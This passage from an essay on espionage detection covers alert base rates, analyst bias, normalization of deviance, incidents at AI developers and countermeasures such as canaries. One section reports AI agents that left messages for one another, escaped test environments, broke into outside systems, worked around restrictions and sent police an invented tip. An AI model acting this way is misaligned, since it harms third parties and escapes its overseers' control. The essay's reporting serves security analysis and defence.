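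The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its customers. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected, of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Spies stayed much longer, with a median of 122 days, and so did North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired.

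In 52 per cent of cases the victim found the first evidence itself. Outsiders told the victim in 34 per cent, and the attackers in the remaining 14 per cent. In ransomware cases the attackers told the victim 44 per cent of the time, because extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, which helps to explain their longer dwell times.

The 34 per cent is not the share of victims that had dismissed a warning. Some of the 34 per cent probably had no warning, since intruders often hide in routers and similar devices that ordinary security software cannot monitor. And a company that finds an intruder itself may have wrongly closed several earlier alerts. Belgacom's own experts found the British spying software, but only a year after the first emails went missing.

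Dwell time has a different problem. It can be measured only for intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose intruders break into eleven companies. Five notice after 10 days, and the other six have had an undetected spy in their network for a year. The recorded median is 10 days. If the six then buy better tools and find their spies, the median jumps to a year, although the defenders have improved. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean workers, so the rise is weak evidence of whether companies got better or worse at noticing intruders.

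Old records rarely settle the question. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that companies typically keep logs for only 90 days, less time than the median spy stays.

### Why most alerts are false

Security staff have good reason to expect a false alarm. Suppose a company's network handles a million logins a day, and an intruder makes ten of them. A detector flags 90 per cent of the intruder's logins and only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which would be a very good detector. Each day it produces:

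- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts are true. A detector that caught all the intruder's logins would barely change this, because it would add one true alert to the thousand false ones. To make half the alerts true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one harmless login in 110,000.

An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time but would never catch the intruder. Reading every alert, at ten minutes each, would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The company would do better to combine evidence from more than one detector. If a second detector of the same quality worked independently of the first, both would flag about eight of the intruder's logins and only one harmless login, so 89 per cent of the logins flagged by both would be real intrusions.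 In practice, detectors are seldom independent, because the same unusual but harmless event can set off both.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed security alerts at an American supercomputing centre. Its network monitor raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. Software handled some of them automatically from 2020. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. At least 27 per cent came from failed attacks, and 49 per cent were benign triggers, in which the detector correctly spots the activity it was built to spot, but that activity has a legitimate purpose.

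Even 0.01 per cent of the 115 million alerts is more than 11,000, and the centre suffered only eleven successful attacks in that period. In November 2021 one attacker set off more than a thousand alerts by breaking into a database server and using it to attack other computers. A spy who quietly copied files from the same server would have set off far fewer. Four of the eleven attacks could not have been detected from the network alerts. The centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so a bank or a ministry would probably see a different mixture of alerts.

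The much-quoted figure of 99 per cent false alarms is weaker evidence, because it comes from one lead analyst's remark. It appears in the title of *99% False Positives*, for which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. They found that most of what analysts loosely call false alarms are benign triggers, in which a rule correctly detects activity that turns out to be harmless. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale raised an alarm, and the analysts could not switch the rule off without missing real attacks. Another team chased a flood of strange traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool, and the network staff at the next desks knew nothing about it either.

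Other counts of false alerts depend on how much the alerts were filtered first. SC Media reports that the security firm Arctic Wolf classed as false 71 per cent of the alerts its customers received in the year to April 2025. Arctic Wolf sells alert filtering, so these alerts had presumably been through some already.

The closest thing to a measurement of how often teams wrongly ignore alerts also comes from the industry. The Hacker News (2026) published an analysis of 25 million alerts, in which nearly 1 per cent of confirmed incidents had started with an alert ranked as low-severity or informational. Busy teams often leave these unread. The ranking therefore worked for about 99 per cent of confirmed incidents, but a careful spy would try to trigger only low-ranked alerts.

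### Missing what is rare

People become worse at spotting something when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and an experiment with a simulated office job found it for cyberattacks. Participants handled 300 emails containing personal information. Attacks made up 20 per cent of the emails for some participants, 5 per cent for others and 1 per cent for the rest. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the lowest rate, and accuracy fell more steeply as attacks became rarer. Each participant in the 1 per cent group saw only three attacks, so the result depends on pooling many people.

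When attacks are rare, a doubtful email is more likely to be harmless, so it is sensible for a person who wants to be right as often as possible to demand stronger evidence before calling it an attack. But *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, which reports three experiments on fraudulent emails, found that rarity can also reduce people's ability to tell fraudulent emails from harmless ones. Changing the standard of proof would not make up for that loss. Participants did little better than chance throughout, and they were overconfident.

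The effect limits what filters can achieve, because a filter that stops more attacks makes the remaining ones rarer and so easier for staff to miss.

Experienced analysts do better than this on real alarms, though they often cannot correctly explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve analysts at a European security centre half an hour to judge six alarms from their own systems. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, but could correctly explain only 22 of those 60. On one alarm, caused by developers' ordinary work, eleven analysts gave the right verdict but only one gave the right reason, and some said that it had felt normal.

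The feeling that things are normal is weak evidence against espionage, because spies try to look normal. Three of the twelve analysts wrongly dismissed an alarm about a computer that was trying to contact an attacker's server. The firewall had blocked the connection, but a computer that attempts one is probably already infected. One of the weaker participants justified a verdict with the words "action was prevented, it is OK". The study is small, and its paper is inconsistent about whether one of the six alarms was false.

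### When software says an email is harmless

Many companies now use AI systems to sort alerts before people see them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested one sold by Microsoft, Bono's employer. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and asked each to judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided. The second saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labeled malicious at the top of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order but did not know about the AI.

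If analysts checked only the emails that the AI had marked as malicious, they found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as the unaided group. But Bono also planted one malicious email in each queue with a false verdict of "harmless" and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed this email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the unaided group. When the AI instead marked a harmless email as malicious, the two groups misjudged it about equally often.

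The analysts had reason to trust the AI's "harmless" verdicts. Bono had told them that these were right 95 per cent of the time, and trusting them made the analysts much better at clearing emails that really were harmless (86 per cent against 65). The order of the queue may also have contributed, since by the sixth email they had seen everything the AI rated dangerous.

Bono concludes that people add little by checking emails the AI has cleared, and that companies should let the AI close them. This is probably right for ordinary fraud but riskier for espionage. The analysts who saw the false verdict still caught the planted email more than half the time, and nobody would have looked at it if the AI had closed it. A patient attacker could also keep testing emails until he found a kind that the AI clears.

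When attacks are rare, a system that catches nearly all of them can still pass on mostly false alarms. *SIR-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark published in April, reports that an AI agent recognized 97.1 per cent of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4 per cent of 319 false alarms. It estimates that human analysts under time pressure recognize 85–90 per cent of real incidents and reject 70–80 per cent of false alarms. Most of the benchmark's cases were real incidents, but at the supercomputing centre only one alert in 10,000 was connected with a successful attack. If the agent did equally well there, it would pass on 97 of the 100 real alerts in every million, along with 266,000 false ones, and people would still have to find one real alert among about 2,700.

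### Does it help to list the alternatives?

Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes, is a popular explanation for intelligence failures. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to counter it. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks in each cell whether the two are consistent. The analyst discards evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

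With such a table in March 1943, Dönitz's staff would have set aside the Allied position reports that radar could explain, because those were consistent with both a safe and a broken cipher, and examined the ones it could not.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training in it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. The right answer, calculated with Bayes' rule, was a tribe with a probability of 46 per cent.

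| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Guessing would have produced about six right answers in each group. The training improved the step that Dönitz's staff got wrong, but analysts lost as much accuracy elsewhere. The method doesn't account for how likely each hypothesis was to begin with, so most analysts who used it ignored the population figures. They can also discard weak evidence that would matter when taken together, such as a run of disturbed U-boat meetings in patrolled waters, because they would probably delete each meeting as consistent with both hypotheses.

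Other trials have been no more encouraging. An experiment on the version of the method that the British Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff found no significant reduction in confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, by Lehner and Adelman, used a more realistic task and found that the method reduced the bias only in people without experience of analysis. Experienced analysts showed less bias even without it. The study had just 24 participants.

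Trained analysts may be less biased than the method assumes. In another experiment, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets compared two hypotheses. About two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence. However, the researchers had already labelled each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, so the experiment did not test whether analysts would mislabel evidence, as the German staff did.

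Adjusting and averaging analysts' answers helped more than the table did. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) took the probabilities from the same 50 analysts, adjusted them so each person's added up to 100 per cent, and averaged them across people. This cut the error by 61 per cent. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so it would have helped less with a naval staff whose members all believed the same wrong thing about Enigma.

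### Getting used to a warning

Sociologists who study accidents have looked at whole organizations instead of individuals. The best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986 when rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers gradually came to expect damage that the design did not allow for, and that nobody had simply gambled with the crew's lives. Each time the damage recurred, they analysed it, found a cause, calculated that there was still a margin of safety and approved the next flight. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

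The German navy's inquiries followed a similar course, and each verdict made the next anomaly look more familiar. The shuttle engineers had an advantage over the navy because they could recover the seals and measure the damage, but they still became used to it.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold would stiffen the seals. They had seen damage after warm flights as well as cold ones, which weakened their case. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights below 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The CIA made the same omission as the engineers when it reviewed its lost agents without systematically studying those who had survived.

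Barry Turner had found a slower version of the pattern in 84 British reports on accidents between 1965 and 1975. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events that contradict an organization's beliefs about danger accumulate without anyone connecting them. Two of the recurring features he identified also appear in the espionage cases. Organizations dismissed complaints from outsiders because they assumed outsiders knew less than their own experts. They were also distracted by what Turner called decoys, real problems that drew attention away from a worse one. Radiation from the Metox receiver was one such decoy.

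Neither study can show how often ignored warnings lead to disaster. Turner read accident reports, which seldom cover organizations that ignored the same kind of warning and came to no harm. Vaughan studied one decision in great depth. Their work is good evidence of how a reasonable group can explain away a warning, but much weaker evidence that any particular group is doing so now.

### From experiments to admirals

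The prevalence effect should carry over fairly well to security staff who work through long queues of alerts, because the experiments resemble their job. It explains much less about Admiral Maertens, who had weeks to consider a single question.

The experiments on intelligence analysts are further from real inquiries. Dhami and colleagues' participants had 14 months' experience on average and worked alone, on paper, with evidence they knew to be accurate. The researchers argue that a method that fails on such a simple task is unlikely to help on a messier one. That is plausible, but the method is also supposed to help analysts consider every possibility, and the task named all four tribes, so nearly everyone considered them all. Maertens's inquiry went wrong at this earlier stage, because he left out cryptanalysis. If he had filled in a table with a column for cryptanalysis, he would at least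 have had to write something there.

Experiments with fictional tribes cannot reproduce the pressures that boards and commanders regularly face. None of the participants had to report a failure of their own department or ask for 150,000 new rotors. The case histories suggest that these pressures matter a great deal. A general weakness in human reasoning would hardly explain, for example, why the FBI's search for a second mole focused so consistently on another agency.

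### Knowing how it ended

One weakness of case histories is that their writers and readers already know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war with four possible outcomes. Those told that a particular outcome had happened judged it to have been more likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. This hindsight bias makes a missed warning look clearer than it was.

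Historians and official inquiries add to the effect when they pick out the warnings that proved right. The report from Washington in August 1943 looks decisive on its own, but to judge the officers who doubted it, we would need to know how many other tips they received that summer and how many were nonsense. Similarly, an investigator who traces a breach to one alert reads that alert by itself, while the analyst who closed it may have had a thousand others to read that day.

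It is fairer to judge a past decision only by what people knew at the time. Diaries and memos are better for this than interviews, because hindsight also affects witnesses' memories. Judged this way, some of the verdicts look much more reasonable, such as the U-boat commander's belief that a Portuguese submarine had found him at Tarrafal. Others, such as the conclusion Dönitz's staff drew from the Allied position reports, would have been bad reasoning even if no one had broken Enigma.

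## What evidence of espionage might an AI developer explain away?

Historians can check the German navy's conclusions against its diaries, but AI developers keep such records private. Outsiders therefore know about the developers' security incidents mainly from court papers, press reports and company statements.

A spy at an AI company might want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The spy might also want the company's plans or its training methods, including notes on which experiments failed.

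A model's weights take up far more space than the other secrets a thief might want. A trillion weights stored in one byte each take up a terabyte. A one-gigabit connection could transfer that in a little over two hours, and a security team should notice the spike in traffic. A thief could instead spread the copying over 90 days at about 11 gigabytes a day, or one megabit per second, which is roughly what a video call uses. Two thousand pages of plain text take up only about six megabytes, and an employee can memorize the best ideas.

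| Target | Possible signs inside the company | Possible signs outside | Harmless explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Large or long transfers; unusual access to stored copies | A model that behaves almost identically | A backup; a move between data centres |
| Training methods | Documents copied to personal accounts | A rival that skips known dead ends | An employee keeping samples of his work; published research |
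| Plans | A hidden microphone; odd logins to chat or email | A rival that anticipates announcements | Gossip; good guesswork |

Stolen model weights do not expire as an Enigma key sheet did, though they lose value as better models appear. If a government ran a stolen model only on its own computers, that use would cause the developer no visible loss comparable to the German navy's lost tankers, so there would be nothing of that kind to explain.

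Weights have leaked before. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, said someone had broken into its code repositories, and its image model soon circulated online. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A year later an anonymous user uploaded a model whose answers closely resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. These leaks were easy to recognize because the leakers published the files, which a spy would not do.

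### A hacker in OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives told the staff in April, but not the public or the FBI. They had decided the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, they also reasoned that no customer or partner information had been stolen and that the breach did not threaten national security.

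The executives may well have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but that was little reason to think the forum was secure. If he could get in, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. "No known ties" also meant only that OpenAI had not found any, and the FBI could have looked in places that OpenAI could not.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the breach. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote a memo to the board saying that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. His argument did not depend on who the hacker was. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. The company told the Times that his security concerns had not led to the dismissal, but Aschenbrenner has said that the company named the memo as a major reason. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed a phishing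 attempt on its employees, which Fortune (2024) linked to the rivalry between the United States and China. The attempt supports his view of the threat, but it is not evidence about who entered the forum in 2023.

### An engineer's explanation at Google

The clearest example of an AI developer accepting an innocent explanation comes from Google. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors said he copied the text into the Notes program on his computer and converted it to PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

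According to the March 2024 indictment, Google detected Ding uploading more files in early December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

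Employees do keep samples of their work, so his story was plausible. Google could have tested it by searching the same records on the day he told it. He had already uploaded the documents by then, but a search might have stopped him from downloading them to a personal computer, which he did shortly before he resigned that month.

Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that the former Google engineer's defence argued at trial that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

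### A microphone behind a television

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found one in a conference room where executives discussed research and strategy. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with a small piece of toilet paper. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company called the FBI, which arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. In November the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that he had pleaded not guilty.

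The FBI alleges that in the days before, he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and the locations of executives' meetings. An engineering lead could have many ordinary reasons for such searches, and hardly anyone would have investigated if they had been the only evidence. The FBI also says cameras recorded him checking behind the television on 5 October, after the team had removed the device. Forlini considers his return to the room a continued breakdown in security, and it may have been, but it also gave the investigators some of their best evidence.

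OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But a microphone could have recorded conversations in the room without access to any of these, so what people had said there is more relevant. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that any recording got out.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a new security company, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and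 Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed limited access to these business systems but said that the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, failing to disclose all of its testing and breaking the rules of the programme that lets outsiders look for flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum and followed good research practice. A young security company gains from making a breach look serious, and its target gains from making it look minor. The breach did not yield the weights, but the Slack messages could have been valuable to someone who wants to know what Anthropic is planning.

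Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. According to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), the company also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. How strongly that suggests nobody else did depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch a quieter intruder. Suppose there was initially a 10 per cent chance that someone else had exploited the flaws. If the company's records would reveal nine in ten such intruders, finding none lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. If they would reveal only half, it stays above 5 per cent.

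### When a rival catches up

A developer could also suspect espionage when a competitor suddenly improves. A rival can catch up by stealing, but also by hiring the developer's staff, reading published papers, discovering the same thing independently, or using distillation, which means training its model on another model's outputs. Often several of these happen together.

The improvement itself is weak evidence of theft. Suppose a capable rival had a 60 per cent chance of catching up this year honestly and an 80 per cent chance with stolen secrets. Its success would raise a 5 per cent suspicion of theft only to 6.6 per cent. More specific evidence could separate the explanations better:

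| Explanation | What would support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Matching internal numbers; peculiarities of a model that the owner never released | The thief may retrain the model or keep it private |
| Distillation | Linked accounts sending masses of similar questions; copied phrasing | AI-written text is all over the web |
| Hiring | Progress in an area soon after its specialists arrive | They may bring skill, stolen documents or both |
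| Published work | Other teams get similar results from the same papers | A rival can use the papers and steal as well |
| Independent discovery | Dated records of experiments, including failures | The rival has little reason to show them |

The distillation disputes became serious in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model. OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they thought were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service the previous autumn. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Copied phrasing alone could not show whether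 DeepSeek had trained on those outputs deliberately, because it would be expected either way.

DeepSeek had also published its main training method, and within days researchers at Berkeley reproduced some of R1's behaviour in a small model for about $30. So the method worked without stolen secrets, but DeepSeek might still have used OpenAI's outputs.

In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic cited shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the accounts, which distinguish distillation from accidental copying much better than similar phrasing does. It is harder to say how much the rivals' models gained. For comparison, DeepSeek had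 used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train a set of smaller models, more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to it.

An AI developer could blame distillation for a rival's progress and overlook theft, much as the German navy blamed radar for its losses and overlooked its broken codes. Distillation does happen, leaves traces in the developer's own logs, and explains a good deal of a rival's progress. Finding it should make theft seem less likely, but does not rule theft out. The best evidence for telling the two apart would be signs that the rival has something the model's answers do not reveal.

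One such test uses the last step of a language model. The model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, by a table *W* that has one row for each of the *V* word fragments it can produce:

scores = *W* × *h*

*V* might be 100,000 and *d* only 4,096, in which case the scores always lie within a slice of the 100,000-dimensional space that has at most 4,096 dimensions. *W* determines the slice. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed that outsiders can work out this slice if a service reveals enough about its probabilities, and that it can serve as a model's signature. An unaltered stolen copy would have the same slice as the owner's model, whereas a distilled model would normally have its own table and therefore its own slice. The test doesn't work if the thief hides the probabilities, and retraining the table would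 make the match less exact.

Hiring is harder to separate from theft, because the same person can bring both experience and documents. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of using recruitment as a form of espionage. These are allegations, but they illustrate why a list of former employees now at a rival is poor evidence for or against theft.

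A developer can also make the opposite mistake and blame every surprise on theft. It is more comfortable to believe that a rival cheated than that its engineers are as good as one's own. An AI company that makes this mistake could underestimate its competitors, as German cryptographers did.

### Break-ins by the company's own agents

AI developers' own agents can also cause anomalies, a source the German navy did not have. In May 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI training run began leaving messages for one another on a server that stores software packages. By 26 May they had used the server to reach the internet indirectly, and on 26 June they took control of it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, took these dates from an OpenAI presentation. The activity seems to have been discovered on 4 July, when the agents overloaded the server and caused an outage.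 OpenAI cancelled the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw.

A busy IT department might have blamed the outage on an ordinary fault, as Belgacom did with its missing email. OpenAI investigated instead, but its repair did not end the problem. It later reported that agents had used a separate, previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Willison's account, OpenAI realized it was responsible only when it asked for some credentials to be canceled and learned that they already had been, because the attacker had used them. Neither company could have identified the attacker so easily without the other's information, much as the Atlantic Section needed the convoy files to prove its case.

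Anthropic had similar trouble finding out what its models had done. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told the tests were cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) missed a set that also involved internet access. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

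The wider search also found the four known cases again. This was a useful check, because missing them would have made the search hard to trust. But all four came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would have caught a very different kind of case.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes lesser incidents, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. For example, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions to reach data. The company judged the effects minimal. In one July incident, a model posing as someone who might know about an unsolved murder sent Philadelphia police an invented tip. The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent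 fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

It is reasonable to infer that an intruder could hide behind such activity, though no public case shows one doing so. Suppose a company gets 50 alerts a month about unexpected connections, one of them caused by an intruder. If the company's own AI agents cause another 450, the intruder's share of the alerts falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Staff who have traced the last hundred alerts to a badly behaved model would have good reason to expect the same of the next one. An intruder who had stolen an agent's credentials could even act under its name.

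Signs that an AI did something would not show whose AI it was. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. Cathedral used agents too. A better test would compare the server's records with the transcripts of the developer's agents. If the transcripts are complete and none contains the action, the developer's agents probably did not do it. A match would make an intruder less likely but would not rule one out, since outsiders can plant instructions for an agent in the web pages or files it reads.

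### How far the comparison with Enigma goes

None of these incidents shows an AI developer explaining away anomalies for years while an adversary read its secrets, as the German navy did. Google came closest when it accepted Ding's story, but it corrected itself within three weeks. OpenAI knew that someone had broken into its forum in 2023, and the dispute was over what the breach meant. OpenAI also called the FBI about the microphone, and Anthropic shut Cathedral out on the day it noticed the intrusion.

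This is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders mostly hear about the cases that companies recognized. The public learned of the forum breach about fifteen months after OpenAI's staff did, and only because two people told a newspaper. A company that wrongly dismissed a warning would not know it had a breach to announce, and a successful spy would have good reason to keep quiet, as the British did about Enigma for almost thirty years after the war.

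## What would counter the pattern at an AI developer?

The German navy's inquiries went wrong at several points. A developer that corrected only one of those faults could still miss a spy, so it would need several measures together. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from case histories and expert opinion, because hardly anyone has tested them in trials.

### Investigators from outside

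Admiral Maertens cleared a cipher that his own division ran. An AI developer could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning any espionage inquiry to people who neither built nor operate the system in question. That would exclude the engineers who designed the servers holding the model weights and the security team, whose monitoring may have failed. The investigators could come from an outside firm or a small unit that reports to the board.

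Newcomers can be effective at finding weaknesses. Lieutenant Frowein, who was new to Enigma, showed within about six months how to solve it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. These two successes may be unrepresentative, because outside inspections that find nothing attract less notice.

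Investigators also need some power to act, which the German army's doubting analysts never had. A sensible compromise would let investigators themselves order steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed, such as replacing credentials or stopping all transfers of model weights for three days. Anything larger would go to the board, and directors who refused would have to write down why.

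Review by outsiders mainly requires a few salaries and the time of the engineers who have to explain everything. The main risk is that outsiders don't know what is normal and may mistake a nightly backup for a theft. The people who run the system should therefore give evidence, but they should not decide whether a theft occurred.

### Thresholds written in advance

The Allies' slowness to replace Naval Cypher No. 3 shows how officers in the middle of a crisis tend to ask for more proof, so it helps to decide beforehand how much is enough. The threshold is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and each of these precautions would prevent it:

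| Precaution | Assumed cost | Probability at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all staff credentials | $200,000 | 0.02% |
| Rebuild the servers that control access to the weights | $20 million | 2% |
| Move training to an isolated network | $300 million | 30% |

The first threshold is so low that the company should replace credentials on a schedule, without waiting for a suspicion.

The loss is the hardest number to estimate. For stolen training methods, the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole methods a year ahead of its own could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

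Staff cannot read a probability off a screen, so a written rule would have to count events. Suppose a company has on average three anomalies a quarter that nobody can explain, even with no spy present, and an intruder would double that number. If the anomalies are independent, the results would be:

| Anomalies needed to trigger action | Quarters that reach it with no spy | Quarters that reach it with a spy |
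|---|---|---|
| Three | 58% | 94% |
| Seven | 3% | 39% |

A threshold of three would trigger needless action in most quarters. With a threshold of seven, the company would act needlessly about once every seven or eight years and have an 86 per cent chance of reacting to the intruder within a year.

The rule also needs a second stage. If anomalies continue at the higher rate after the company replaces its keys, it should rebuild the system instead of replacing the keys again.

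Someone also has to carry out the rule. Microsoft's stolen signing key still worked in 2023 because the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand. Replacing them automatically would have been safer than setting a date in a plan.

Staff can defeat a count of anomalies by explaining them away one at a time, as Dönitz's staff did with the Allied position reports. They should remove an anomaly from the count only after a test that can distinguish espionage from an innocent cause, not because someone has a plausible explanation.

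### Canaries

A theft of files may leave the owner no anomaly to count, but canaries can create one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting slightly altered training recipes, settings or internal documents and watching for them to turn up elsewhere.

Suppose a developer plants a different false detail in each of four places:

| Place | False detail | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
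| Training recipe | A setting of 0.000317 | 40 researchers |
| Plan for buying data | An invented publisher with a working email address | 12 people |
| Forecast of chip orders | An invented supplier with a working email address | 8 people |
| File on a backup server | A fake access key that sets off an alarm when someone tries it | Nobody |

If a stranger writes to the invented publisher, the data plan has almost certainly leaked, because the name appears nowhere else, but the email does not show how. One of the twelve readers could be a mole, could have mentioned the name at dinner, or could have had an account broken into. The company's own software could also have leaked it, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI assistants with broad access may show restricted information to unauthorized people.

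Suppose strangers write to both the publisher and the supplier, and only two employees can read both documents. Those two would come under suspicion, but an intruder with an administrator's rights could have read both too. An alarm from the fake key would make an intruder more likely, because neither employee had any reason to open that file. To test whether an employee was the source, the company could show the two employees a new false detail on paper and never type it into a computer. If that detail leaked, a person had passed it on, though not necessarily on purpose.

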